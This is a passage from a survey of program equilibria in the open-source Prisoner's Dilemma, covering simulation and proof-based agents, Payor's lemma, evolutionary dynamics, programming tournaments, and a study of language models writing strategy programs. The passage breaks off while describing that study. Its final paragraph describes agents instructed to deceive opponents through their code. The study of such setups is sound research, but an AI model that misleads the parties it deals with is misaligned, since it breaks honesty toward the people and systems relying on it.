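| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Like FairBot, this agent cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. It also needs its opponent's program to finish. Oesterheld assumes that all programs do, or that the rules count a program that runs forever as making a fixed move, such as defecting.

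### Simulating a whole history

With three players, the same design may never halt. Suppose each program stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. It then starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, which is more than one if ε is below ½, and each of those can start more. The probability that the process ever ends is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% if ε is 0.1. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives this calculation and a way to avoid the problem.

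Their programs set the depth of the simulation in advance. Each program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. This count, T, is the program's time step.

- If T is 0, the program moves at once.
- Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of the list. Removing numbers from the front puts the simulated programs at time steps 0 to T − 1.

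The program now has a history of T simulated rounds and chooses its move as a player would in a repeated game. For example, it can punish a player who defected three rounds ago, whereas the original design has access to only one earlier move. The simulated programs cannot detect that they are in a simulation, just as players in a repeated game that might end after any round don't know whether the current round is the last.

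Each simulation runs at an earlier time step than the program that started it, so the process ends. The number of simulations grows exponentially with T, however, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite. Most simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse the results, the expected running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, as long as choosing a move from a given history is fast.

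### Which outcomes can simulating programs sustain?

Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare source code can sustain any reachable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. Cooper and colleagues asked how much of this range programs can cover by simulating each other, without requiring identical source code.

If all the programs read the same random list, they can sustain every outcome that gives each player strictly more than the payoff the others could force on that player, including outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices. The programs also get private random numbers, but they can detect and punish an opponent that uses them.

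Without a shared list, each program is at its own time step and the simulations no longer match. This makes little difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, because each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on its own move and a part that depends only on the opponent's. For games with this property, Cooper and colleagues prove that private randomness is enough to sustain every outcome that the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as it gives each player more than the others could force it down to.

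In their example of a game without this property, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does. The other two pirates must therefore act together to punish a defector this way.

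Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability ¾. The program decides using a random number far enough down the list that the number stays the same throughout any one pirate's simulations. Pirates 2 and 3 each see defection in all their simulated rounds or in none, so they learn nothing by looking at more rounds. Because their lists are separate, each sees defection with probability ¾, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does.

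If pirates 2 and 3 each hire a lawyer on seeing defection, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 with probability ¾ and 10 with probability ¼, which averages 13. Pirate 1 therefore averages 10.75 overall by defecting, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the other two punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. It is an equilibrium when the programs use a shared list, because pirates 2 and 3 then see the same history and punish together.

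A cleverer simulation can sometimes do better. In another of their examples, Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2. If Player 1 sends the money, it doubles to $6, and Player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. Player 2 can submit a program that always returns the $4. Player 1's program runs Player 2's program twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4.

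Player 1's program needs the second test run. With only one, Player 2 could submit a program that is greedy with probability ¼. That program would pass the test ¾ of the time and then get an average of $3, for an expected payoff of $2.25 instead of the $2 it would get by being honest. With two test runs, it passes only 9/16 of the time, and its expected payoff falls to about $1.69. The time-step programs cannot sustain this outcome without shared randomness.

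Even so, Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulating programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. The proof covers all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it and that always finish, whatever moves the others make. Any such program has, in effect, a random time step and detects only deviations at earlier steps. A pirate that defects only at late steps will therefore often go undetected. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes these programs can sustain.

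### Do simulating and proof-based agents cooperate with each other?

CliqueBots by different authors defect against each other, and the same might happen if one programmer chose proof search and another chose simulation. Oesterheld showed that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. Let A be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and B be "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot":

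1. PA proves □A → B, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does.
2. PA proves B → A. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move, so if FairBot cooperates, it cooperates too.
3. PA therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so the ε-grounded FairBot does too.

Playing the ε-grounded FairBot is much like playing a copy of oneself, because it usually makes the same move as its opponent.

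The proof in PA also has to cover a randomized program here. Oesterheld represents the randomness as an infinite string of bits that the program reads as input. If ε is 1/8, the program cooperates immediately when the first three bits are 0. The proof then has only two cases to consider, strings that begin with three 0s and strings that don't.

CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem against the ε-grounded FairBot. It looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and that implication follows directly from FairBot's rule.

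The original PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. PrudentBot then gets 1 + 2ε on average and the ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε. Each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

Oesterheld's solution is for PrudentBot to require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least some threshold θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two agents cooperate. With θ = 0.9, for example, PrudentBot accepts every ε up to 0.1. Lowering θ doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because PrudentBot still requires proof that the opponent cooperates with it. But the programmer has to choose θ without knowing which values of ε other programmers will use.

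With this change, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium, as long as ε is small enough that defecting brings no gain. CliqueBot still defects against all four. Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, but in practice the ε-grounded FairBot's simulation takes as long as its opponent's proof search, which can be extremely slow.

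### Payor's lemma

James Payor's lemma also gives a simpler argument for proof-based cooperation than Löb's theorem does. The lemma is that, for any statement x, if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distribution, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
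| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

Line 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, so applying the theorem would give x at once. Payor's proof instead uses the assumption a second time, so it needs neither the self-referring sentence ψ nor internal necessitation.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the lemma using a group of people, where x means "everyone in the group cooperates". □x means that the group has verified that it will cooperate, and □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, meaning that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy.

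In these terms, the proof starts from the fact that a group that cooperates is trustworthy, since its prediction of cooperation comes true. So if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it can also verify that it is trustworthy, and by assumption it then cooperates. The group is therefore trustworthy. Because it can check this argument too, it verifies that it is trustworthy, and so it cooperates.

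The proof uses only necessitation, distribution and ordinary logic, so the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, including GL. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* suggests this may be an advantage for agents that reason with probabilities, because Löb's theorem fails in some probabilistic theories. The post's author stands by "some of the core intuitions" but does not fully endorse its result.

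### Agents that assume a proof of their own cooperation

An agent based on the lemma considers what its opponent would do given a proof that the agent cooperates. With x for "the agent cooperates" and y for "the opponent cooperates", its rule is

x ↔ □(□x → y).

Assuming PA is sound, this agent is unexploitable:

1. Suppose the agent cooperates. It has then found a proof of □x → y.
2. PA can check that the agent finds this proof, so PA proves x, and therefore also □x.
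3. Combining these proofs, PA proves y. The opponent therefore cooperates.

This argument doesn't need Löb's theorem either. It also shows why the agent is equivalent to FairBot, as *Is there only one FairBot?* found. The agent cooperates only if PA proves y. Conversely, if PA proves y, it also proves □x → y, so the agent cooperates.

The new formula therefore doesn't change the result of any match, but it makes some results easier to prove. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* shows that two such agents cooperate by ruling out a defection. In terms of levels, the argument is:

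1. Suppose the first agent defects at some level. Then at some lower level v, the second agent defects although the first has cooperated at every level below v.
2. Because the second agent defects at v, there is a level u below v at which the first agent defects although the second has cooperated at every level below u.
3. But u is below v, and the first agent cooperated at every level below v. This is a contradiction, so the first agent never defects. By the same argument, neither does the second.

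The post's author likes this proof because it resembles ordinary reasoning about another person, in which I settle the question by imagining you knowing that I will cooperate and imagining you imagining me. This proof goes two levels deep, while the author's own proof for the usual FairBot formula had to go four.

The lemma also applies to larger groups, and *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* uses it for three agents. Let E be "all three cooperate", and suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove □E → E. PA then proves □(□E → E) → E, so by the lemma PA proves E.

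The group can cooperate without Löb's theorem, but it still relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for safety. If DefectBot replaces one member, E is false, and □E → E becomes □⊥ → ⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this, so the other two agents defect.

### Can the same idea produce a PrudentBot?

These agents still cooperate with CooperateBot. In 2026, forum commenters on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed several ways to make them more prudent without using DefectBot as a test. The proposals are informal, and nobody has reviewed them.

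The post's author suggested considering the opponent's response to a proof that the agent defects as well as to a proof that it cooperates:

x ↔ □(□x → y) ∧ □(□¬x → ¬y)

The agent cooperates if it can prove that the opponent would match its move in both cases. This is close to Danielson's reciprocal cooperation.

After working out FairBot's match against DefectBot, the author concluded that the proposal had a problem that "seems fatal". PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot would defect in response to a proof of defection, which requires assuming that PA is consistent. In fact, the agent never cooperates with anyone. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both x and ¬x, and the two conditionals would make y both true and false. So a proof of both conditionals would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

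Another commenter proposed SharkBot, which keeps the first condition but replaces the second with ¬□(y ∧ □¬x). SharkBot defects if it can prove that the opponent cooperates even though SharkBot provably defects. The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot would cooperate with a copy of itself and with FairBot, and defect against CooperateBot.

Barasz and colleagues' theorem about rank-0 agents rules this out. SharkBot refers to no third program, so if FairBot cooperated with it, SharkBot would also cooperate with CooperateBot. The level method gives an even worse result.

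| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharkBot | D | D | C | C |
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |

FairBot gets 3 and SharkBot gets 0. PA cannot prove that SharkBot cooperates, because SharkBot defects at level 0. So □x is false from level 1 on, which makes □x → y true whatever FairBot does. The safety argument for the agent based on Payor's lemma doesn't apply, because SharkBot's cooperation depends on a search failing, which PA cannot verify. SharkBot also defects against a copy of itself.

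One commenter still preferred SharkBot's condition for agents with limited computing time. If SharkBot runs out of time while looking for a chance to exploit the opponent, it can still cooperate. The post author's agent defects if it runs out of time during its second search, so a slow agent might wrongly conclude that it can get away with defecting.

Another proposal has the agent find the shortest proof that it can get mutual cooperation, then search somewhat longer proofs for a chance to exploit the opponent, and cooperate if it finds none. A peer would then know how far it has to check to be sure that the agent won't switch to exploiting it. The theorem about rank-0 agents doesn't rule this out, because it ignores proof lengths. But the peer would still have to prove that the second search fails, and the proof would have to be short enough for the peer to find, a difficulty that bounded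 PrudentBots already have. The commenter who proposed the idea warned that it "could easily break".

### Agents that measure similarity

In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and four co-authors considered players who cannot read each other's source code and instead see a single number that indicates how similar they are. An agent can cooperate if the two are similar enough by this measure and defect otherwise. They proved that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the source code, and showed in experiments that simple machine-learning methods can learn to cooperate. The result depends on how similarity is measured. If a defector can look similar to a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

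### Programs with continuous parameters

*Parametric Open Source Games*, a preprint by Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), replaces source code with numbers that can change gradually. In its simplest model, each player i chooses a number θᵢ and cooperates with probability σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the other player's number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ sets how strongly each player responds to the other's number, and if γ is 0, neither responds.

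Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in the direction that increases its own payoff. Suppose both players start near θ = 0, where each cooperates about half the time. If Row raises its number enough to increase its probability of cooperating by a small amount d, Column's probability of cooperating rises by γd. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Row loses d from its own extra cooperation and gains 2γd from Column's. The players therefore start moving towards cooperation if γ is above ½ and towards defection if it is below ½.

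For symmetric two-player games with two moves each, Todorov and colleagues prove that the threshold is usually (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S), provided the denominator is positive. In simulations of four standard games, averaged over 20 runs, players switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted value. The formula describes only the first steps of learning. The researchers check whether the final state is an equilibrium by fixing one player's number and testing whether the other could gain by changing its own.

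They also tried a version in which a small neural network determines how players respond to each other. The players learned to cooperate if the network started with coupling above the threshold, but did not do so reliably if it started with no response to either number.

The basic model leaves out the hardest part of modal combat because its rules fix γ. A player who lowers its own number always makes the opponent cooperate less, and neither player can submit a program that ignores the other. The threshold therefore shows how responsive players must be for cooperation, but not why a player would choose to be responsive.

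### The methods compared

| Method | What the agent must know | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search with a budget (DupocBot) | Source code that it can reason about | A search through possibly very long proofs | Unexploitable if its proof system is sound; cooperates with its copy if the budget is large enough |
| Rule based on Payor's lemma | The same as for proof search | An unlimited proof search, but a shorter argument for cooperation | The same as FairBot |
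| ε-grounded FairBot | A program that it can run | About 1/ε program runs against a copy | Cooperates with its copy; expected payoff of at least 1 − ε against any opponent |
| Time-step simulation with a shared random list | Programs that it can run, and the shared list | Stored results, and time that grows as a power of 1/ε | Equilibria for almost all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem |
| Time-step simulation with private random lists | Programs that it can run | The same as with a shared list | Almost the same range in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but fewer outcomes in some other games |
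| Similarity test | One number that measures similarity | A reliable way to measure it | Cooperative equilibria; safety depends on the measure |
| Continuous parameters | The opponent's parameters | Repeated small adjustments | Learning starts towards cooperation if γ is above ½; no guarantee against exploitation |

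## Which agents do well in tournaments and evolving populations?

An agent loses little by cooperating with CooperateBot in a single match. In an evolving population, the loss may be larger, because CooperateBots can multiply and DefectBots can then exploit them. A commenter under the forum post by Barasz and colleagues raised this as an objection to FairBot.

### Can FairBots drift into CooperateBots?

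In an evolutionary model, programs in a large population meet at random, and those with higher average payoffs leave more copies of themselves. At first, all of them are FairBots. A mutation then turns one into a CooperateBot by removing its proof search. Every program still gets 2 in every match, so selection neither favours nor opposes the mutant, and CooperateBots can become common by chance. The commenter expected DefectBots to appear next, exploit the CooperateBots and take over for good. A population of CliqueBots does not drift in this way, because a mutant gets at most 1 against CliqueBots, while CliqueBots get 2 against each other.

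To check the argument, let c be the share of CooperateBots and d the share of DefectBots, with FairBots making up the rest.

| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 − d |
| CooperateBot | 2 − 2d |
| DefectBot | 1 + 2c |

The first few DefectBots do better than FairBots only if CooperateBots have drifted above half of the population (c > ½). As DefectBots spread, they lower CooperateBots' scores more than FairBots' scores. In a population of 40% DefectBots, 35% FairBots and 25% CooperateBots, for example, FairBots average 1.6, DefectBots 1.5 and CooperateBots 1.2, so FairBots have the advantage again. Once the CooperateBots are gone, FairBots do better than DefectBots in any mix of the two.

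Defection therefore lasts only if the FairBots die out by chance. Even then, a new FairBot scores 1 against each DefectBot, the same as DefectBots score against each other, and two FairBots that meet score 2 each. The objection shows that a population of FairBots can suffer waves of defection, but not that it must end in defection, at least as long as agents lose no points for proof search.

PrudentBot blocks this route more directly, because it defects against CooperateBots. PrudentBots added to the population average a payoff of 2 + c − d. This is c more than FairBot's average, so PrudentBots grow whenever there are CooperateBots to exploit. It is also 1 − c − d more than DefectBot's average, which is the combined share of FairBots and PrudentBots, so DefectBots never do better than PrudentBots.

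The commenter replied that PrudentBots can also mutate into FairBots, since the two do equally well when there are no CooperateBots. That is true, but as long as a few PrudentBots survive, their numbers will start to grow again once CooperateBots appear.

The other reply, that PrudentBot fails to punish most kinds of exploitable program, is harder to answer. PrudentBot treats JustBot, which acts like FairBot but has different code, the same way it treats FairBot. A population of PrudentBots could therefore drift into JustBots, and a program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot could then exploit them all.

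### What changes when reading the opponent has a cost?

So far, FairBot has searched for proofs without any penalty. A model posted on the forum LessWrong penalizes agents for this search. Its author calls the post a first draft and asks for a coauthor to check everything carefully.

In this model, an agent loses a small amount of payoff, ε, for each unit of depth. Depth is the number of boxes nested inside each other in the agent's formula, and an agent is at least as deep as any agent its formula refers to. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0 and lose nothing, FairBot has depth 1 and loses ε, and PrudentBot has depth 2 and loses 2ε.

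With even a tiny cost, two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium. Against a FairBot, a player gets 2 by submitting CooperateBot and 2 − ε by submitting another FairBot. DefectBot is the best reply to both CooperateBot and DefectBot. The best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which gets the same cooperation as another PrudentBot would for half the cost. Among these four programs, two DefectBots are therefore the only equilibrium in which each player submits a single program with certainty.

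In a much better equilibrium, both players choose their program at random, submitting CooperateBot with probability ε, PrudentBot with probability ε/2 and FairBot the rest of the time. If ε = 0.1, for example, they submit CooperateBot 10% of the time, PrudentBot 5% and FairBot 85%.

| Program submitted | Against CooperateBot (10%) | Against FairBot (85%) | Against PrudentBot (5%) | Cost | Average after cost |
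|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

Without PrudentBots, CooperateBots would do better than FairBots because they lose no points to proof search. Without CooperateBots to exploit, PrudentBots would lose points on a second test that brings them nothing. Without FairBots, a player would always do better by choosing DefectBot than by choosing CooperateBot. The average score of 1.9 is what two FairBots would get from each other after losing points for their searches, so the players do as well as they would if everyone used FairBot.

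Cooperation can be sustained here with two layers of punishment, one for defectors and one for agents that don't punish defectors, without an endless series of further layers. CooperateBots avoid the burden of punishing defectors, but PrudentBots punish them for this by exploiting them. The post's author had expected DefectBot to be the only equilibrium.

The mix is also an equilibrium when players may submit any modal agent. To do better than 1.9, a program would have to exploit CooperateBot and keep FairBot's cooperation, as PrudentBot does, but at depth 1. The level method shows why no program can do this:

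1. At level 0, FairBot cooperates with every opponent, just as CooperateBot does.
2. At level 1, the action of a depth-1 agent depends only on what its opponent does at level 0. The agent therefore takes the same action against FairBot and CooperateBot.
3. To keep FairBot's cooperation, the agent must cooperate with it at every level, including level 1. It therefore also cooperates with CooperateBot at level 1.
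4. CooperateBot never changes its action, so nothing later makes the depth-1 agent change its own. It goes on cooperating with CooperateBot.

An evolving population does not settle at this mix. In the post's simulations, a small disturbance grew into a slow outward spiral. The post does not prove that this must happen, but a standard test from evolutionary game theory confirms it for the three programs. CooperateBots invade FairBots, PrudentBots invade CooperateBots, and FairBots invade PrudentBots, as in rock, paper, scissors. With ε = 0.1, the invaders' advantages are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with a product of 0.008. In the opposite direction, a lone CooperateBot among PrudentBots scores 1.8 less than they do, a PrudentBot among FairBots scores 0.1 less, and a FairBot among CooperateBots scores 0.1 less, for a product of 0.018. The population spirals outward because the second product is larger.

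The simulated populations followed a large cycle and consisted almost entirely of FairBots most of the time. Eventually CooperateBots became common, PrudentBots spread by exploiting them, and FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots. When ε was small, DefectBots stayed rare for almost all starting mixes.

When proof search lowers an agent's score by ε, a population that starts with nearly all DefectBots stays that way, unlike when proof search carries no penalty. In a population of only DefectBots and FairBots, the FairBots' share grows only if it is above ε. With ε = 0.1, FairBots score less on average than DefectBots until they make up more than 10% of the population.

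The exact results depend on measuring cost by depth. One reader objected that analysing a long program should take more work than analysing a short one, so a FairBot should have a lower cost against CooperateBot than against another FairBot. Another reader found a further equilibrium that uses all four programs, for costs between ¼ and ⅓. With ε = 0.3, it consists of 50% FairBots, 30% CooperateBots, 10% PrudentBots and 10% DefectBots. Each program averages 1.6, compared with 1.7 in the mix without DefectBots.

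### Eight programs with limited proof search

Duclaux and colleagues used their machine-checked results for programs with a proof budget to study evolving populations. The eight programs in their main library are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that run the opponent's code against simple test programs.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Make the move that the opponent makes against CooperateBot |
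| DBot | Make the opposite of the move that the opponent makes against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperate only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that copies its opponent |

In this study, the payoff is 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. As before, it is 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 2 for mutual cooperation. Searching for proofs doesn't reduce a program's payoff, and all the programs that do it have the same search budget.

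The researchers calculated every equilibrium in which players may choose among the eight programs at random. They found 21 "extreme" equilibria, corner points from which all the others can be constructed. The 21 fall into three groups.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Programs used | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
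| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot (½), OBot (⅓), EBot (⅙) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, the minimum needed to stop two programs from invading. No other program appears in all of these equilibria.

1. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, so it averages 3c. To keep this from exceeding 2, c must be at most ⅔.
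2. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DupocBot, so 2c + 3t must be at most 2.
3. The largest possible share for CooperateBot and TitForTatBot together is 8/9, with c = ⅔ and t = 2/9. The remaining 1/9 has to be DupocBot.

The 1/9 figure depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same calculation for these three programs requires a DupocBot share of at least 1/4, because defectors still get 1 when they meet a DupocBot.

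The researchers used *replicator dynamics* to find out which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, a program's share grows when its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below. The researchers started 1,000 populations from random mixes of the eight programs, and all of them reached full cooperation. DupocBot made up at least 15% of every final population.

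| Surviving programs | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DupocBot only | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

DupocBot does well partly because it is at no disadvantage in a population of defectors. It scores 0 against DefectBot, the same as DefectBots score against each other, and 2 against a copy of itself. FairBots recover from a wave of defection in the same way when proof search carries no penalty.

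These runs do not resolve the drift objection, because replicator dynamics leave out mutation and chance. CooperateBots survived in 962 of the 1,000 populations. Once only cooperators remain, they all get a payoff of 2, so selection no longer affects their shares. If random changes then pushed CooperateBots above two-thirds of the population, DefectBots could invade.

### How much depends on the choice of programs?

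Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other libraries. Without CupodBot, every population still reached full cooperation. Adding two "troll" programs reduced the share of populations that did so to 97.5%. One of these programs, DupocTrollBot, defects against DupocBot and cooperates with everyone else, including DefectBot, so DefectBot scores 3 against it while DupocBot scores 0. In 23 of the 1,000 runs, the population was still defecting when the simulation ended. When the researchers also added CIMCIC and its mirror image DIMDID, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's, all the populations cooperated again. CIMCIC survived alongside DupocBot in every population, so DupocBot is not the only proof-searching program that can play this role.

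Two matches in the main library, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, depend on the unsolved question of whether a proof that a search fails fits into the budget. The results so far assume that it does not. If it does, DupocBot cooperates with both programs, and 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 populations were still defecting at the end of the simulation.

Under this assumption, the fully cooperative group becomes smaller by the researchers' own list of outcomes, although they describe it as unchanged. EBot now scores 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against DupocBot, so it averages 2⅔ against a mix of two-thirds CooperateBots and one-third DupocBots. That mix is therefore no longer an equilibrium. DupocBot's minimum of 1/9 stays the same because the mix that reaches it also contains TitForTatBots, which exploit EBot.

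None of the four libraries includes PrudentBot, but the researchers list the outcomes of its matches, from which one can calculate its payoffs.

| Opponent | DefectBot's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff if proofs of failure don't fit | PrudentBot's payoff if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DBot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
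| EBot | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| DupocBot | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CupodBot | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the proofs don't fit, this version of PrudentBot does at least as well as DefectBot against every opponent but never achieves mutual cooperation. It gets the same payoffs as DefectBot from the three programs that survive in cooperative populations, so it can't invade such a population unless CooperateBots make up more than two-thirds of it.

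If the proofs fit, PrudentBot can invade many of these populations. Against a mix of CooperateBots, TitForTatBots and DupocBots, it averages more than 2 whenever there are more than twice as many CooperateBots as TitForTatBots. Two PrudentBots would also form a fully cooperative equilibrium by themselves, so DupocBot would no longer appear in every such equilibrium.

PrudentBot does less well because TitForTatBots defect against any program that exploits CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does. TitForTatBots were the first imitators that a commenter cited as a reason not to exploit CooperateBot. The reply dismissed such imitators as rare, but with this library TitForTatBots survived in 985 of the 1,000 populations.

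The library also contains no CliqueBots and no groups of programs written to help one another. Duclaux and colleagues argue that a much larger library is unnecessary, because adding programs that always do worse than some other program leaves the equilibria unchanged. That is correct, but DupocTrollBot changes how often a population reaches cooperation even though it never appears in a cooperative equilibrium.

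### Tournaments with visible source code

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong in which people submitted programs. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that took the opponent's source code as input. It played one round against every other entry but did not play a copy of itself. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, includes a sample entry that uses TitForTatBot's rule. It runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does.

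Twenty-one people or teams entered the tournament reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, ahead of rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's source code and moved at random, and Sy's was more likely to defect than to cooperate. Some of the other entries used fairly intricate strategies.

A random program would do badly against the theory's agents. FairBot and PrudentBot would find no proof that it cooperates, so they would defect, and it would score lower than DefectBot does. It can do better against programs that rely on test runs, because it may behave differently in each run. Suppose a random program cooperates 40% of the time and plays EBot.

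1. EBot first tests it against DefectBot. It defects with probability 0.6 and so passes.
2. EBot then tests it against CooperateBot and, if necessary, MirrorBot. It cooperates in at least one of these runs with probability 0.64.
3. EBot therefore cooperates with probability 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.38.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the random program averages about 1.37 against EBot. DefectBot would get 1 and CooperateBot would get 0.

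This may help explain the result, but luck probably played a part. Only three points separated the top three programs, each match had a single round, and the leaders' moves were random. Running the same entries again could have produced a different winner.

Some of the other entries were closer to agents from the theory. One entrant complained that at least three people had submitted CooperateBot, which is more than one might expect in a contest between programs written for the occasion. The entrant's own program cooperated with CooperateBot in the hope of tricking other entries.

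Before the tournament, another participant proposed a version of CliqueBot that compares only the first 117 characters of the two programs. Authors could share that opening and write the rest as they liked. This is less fragile than comparing whole programs, but the rest could contain an instruction to defect. The proposer also acknowledged that the rule gives no member of the group an advantage over the others.

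Duclaux and colleagues took some of the programs in their libraries from this tournament. These probably include DBot, EBot and OBot, since Mennen labelled the entries with single letters.

A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, had eleven entries. It used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and let programs simulate each other before each move. At least one entry, AnderBot, ran no simulations and based its moves on the history of the match, starting with a form of tit-for-tat.

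Later, Isaac King ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on Manifold, a website where people bet on the outcomes of questions. They bet on which JavaScript program of up to 240 characters would win. Each program received the opponent's source code and the history of the match, and returned 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect. A proof search doesn't fit in 240 characters. One entry counted how often 1 and 0 appeared in the opponent's code.

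Each participant could enter three programs, and one participant quickly saw how to exploit this by submitting a "ringer" and two "shills". The shills would always cooperate with the ringer, which would always defect against them, and all three would play tit-for-tat against everyone else. Because space was limited, the programs would recognise each other by adding up the numerical codes of the characters in the opponent's text. With the payoffs used here, the ringer would get 3 from each shill in every round, while two ordinary tit-for-tat programs playing each other would get 2 each. Barasz and colleagues' case for PrudentBot does not cover such groups of helpers.

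*Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes a sequel with different rules. Each participant privately submits one program in each of three rounds. The programs play each other, their own copies and all the programs from earlier rounds, and the organisers publish the code after each round. This prevents anyone from entering a ringer and its shills in the same round, but a program from the first round could still recognise and help its author's entry in the third.

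### Programs written by language models

People wrote the entries in these tournaments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs instead.

The first experiment tested whether models can predict what a program will do from its code. Twelve models had to say whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 87.6% of the questions correctly. Replacing all the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered this only to 84.2%, so the model was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Most models did much better when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40.2% to 79.7%. Newer systems have since overtaken all the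 models tested.

Such predictions are less reliable than proofs. An agent that acted on predictions that were 88% accurate would sometimes cooperate with a defector. The models were also less accurate on strategies that use randomness, the kind that won the 2013 tournament.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each run, and the researchers repeated each pairing in ten runs. During play, every program could also read the opponent's current code. The agents had one of three sets of instructions:

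- *Payoff-maximising* agents aimed only for a high score.
- *Cooperative* agents also aimed for a high score, but without deceiving or harming the opponent.
- *Deceptive* agents could mislead the opponent, for example through the way they wrote their code.

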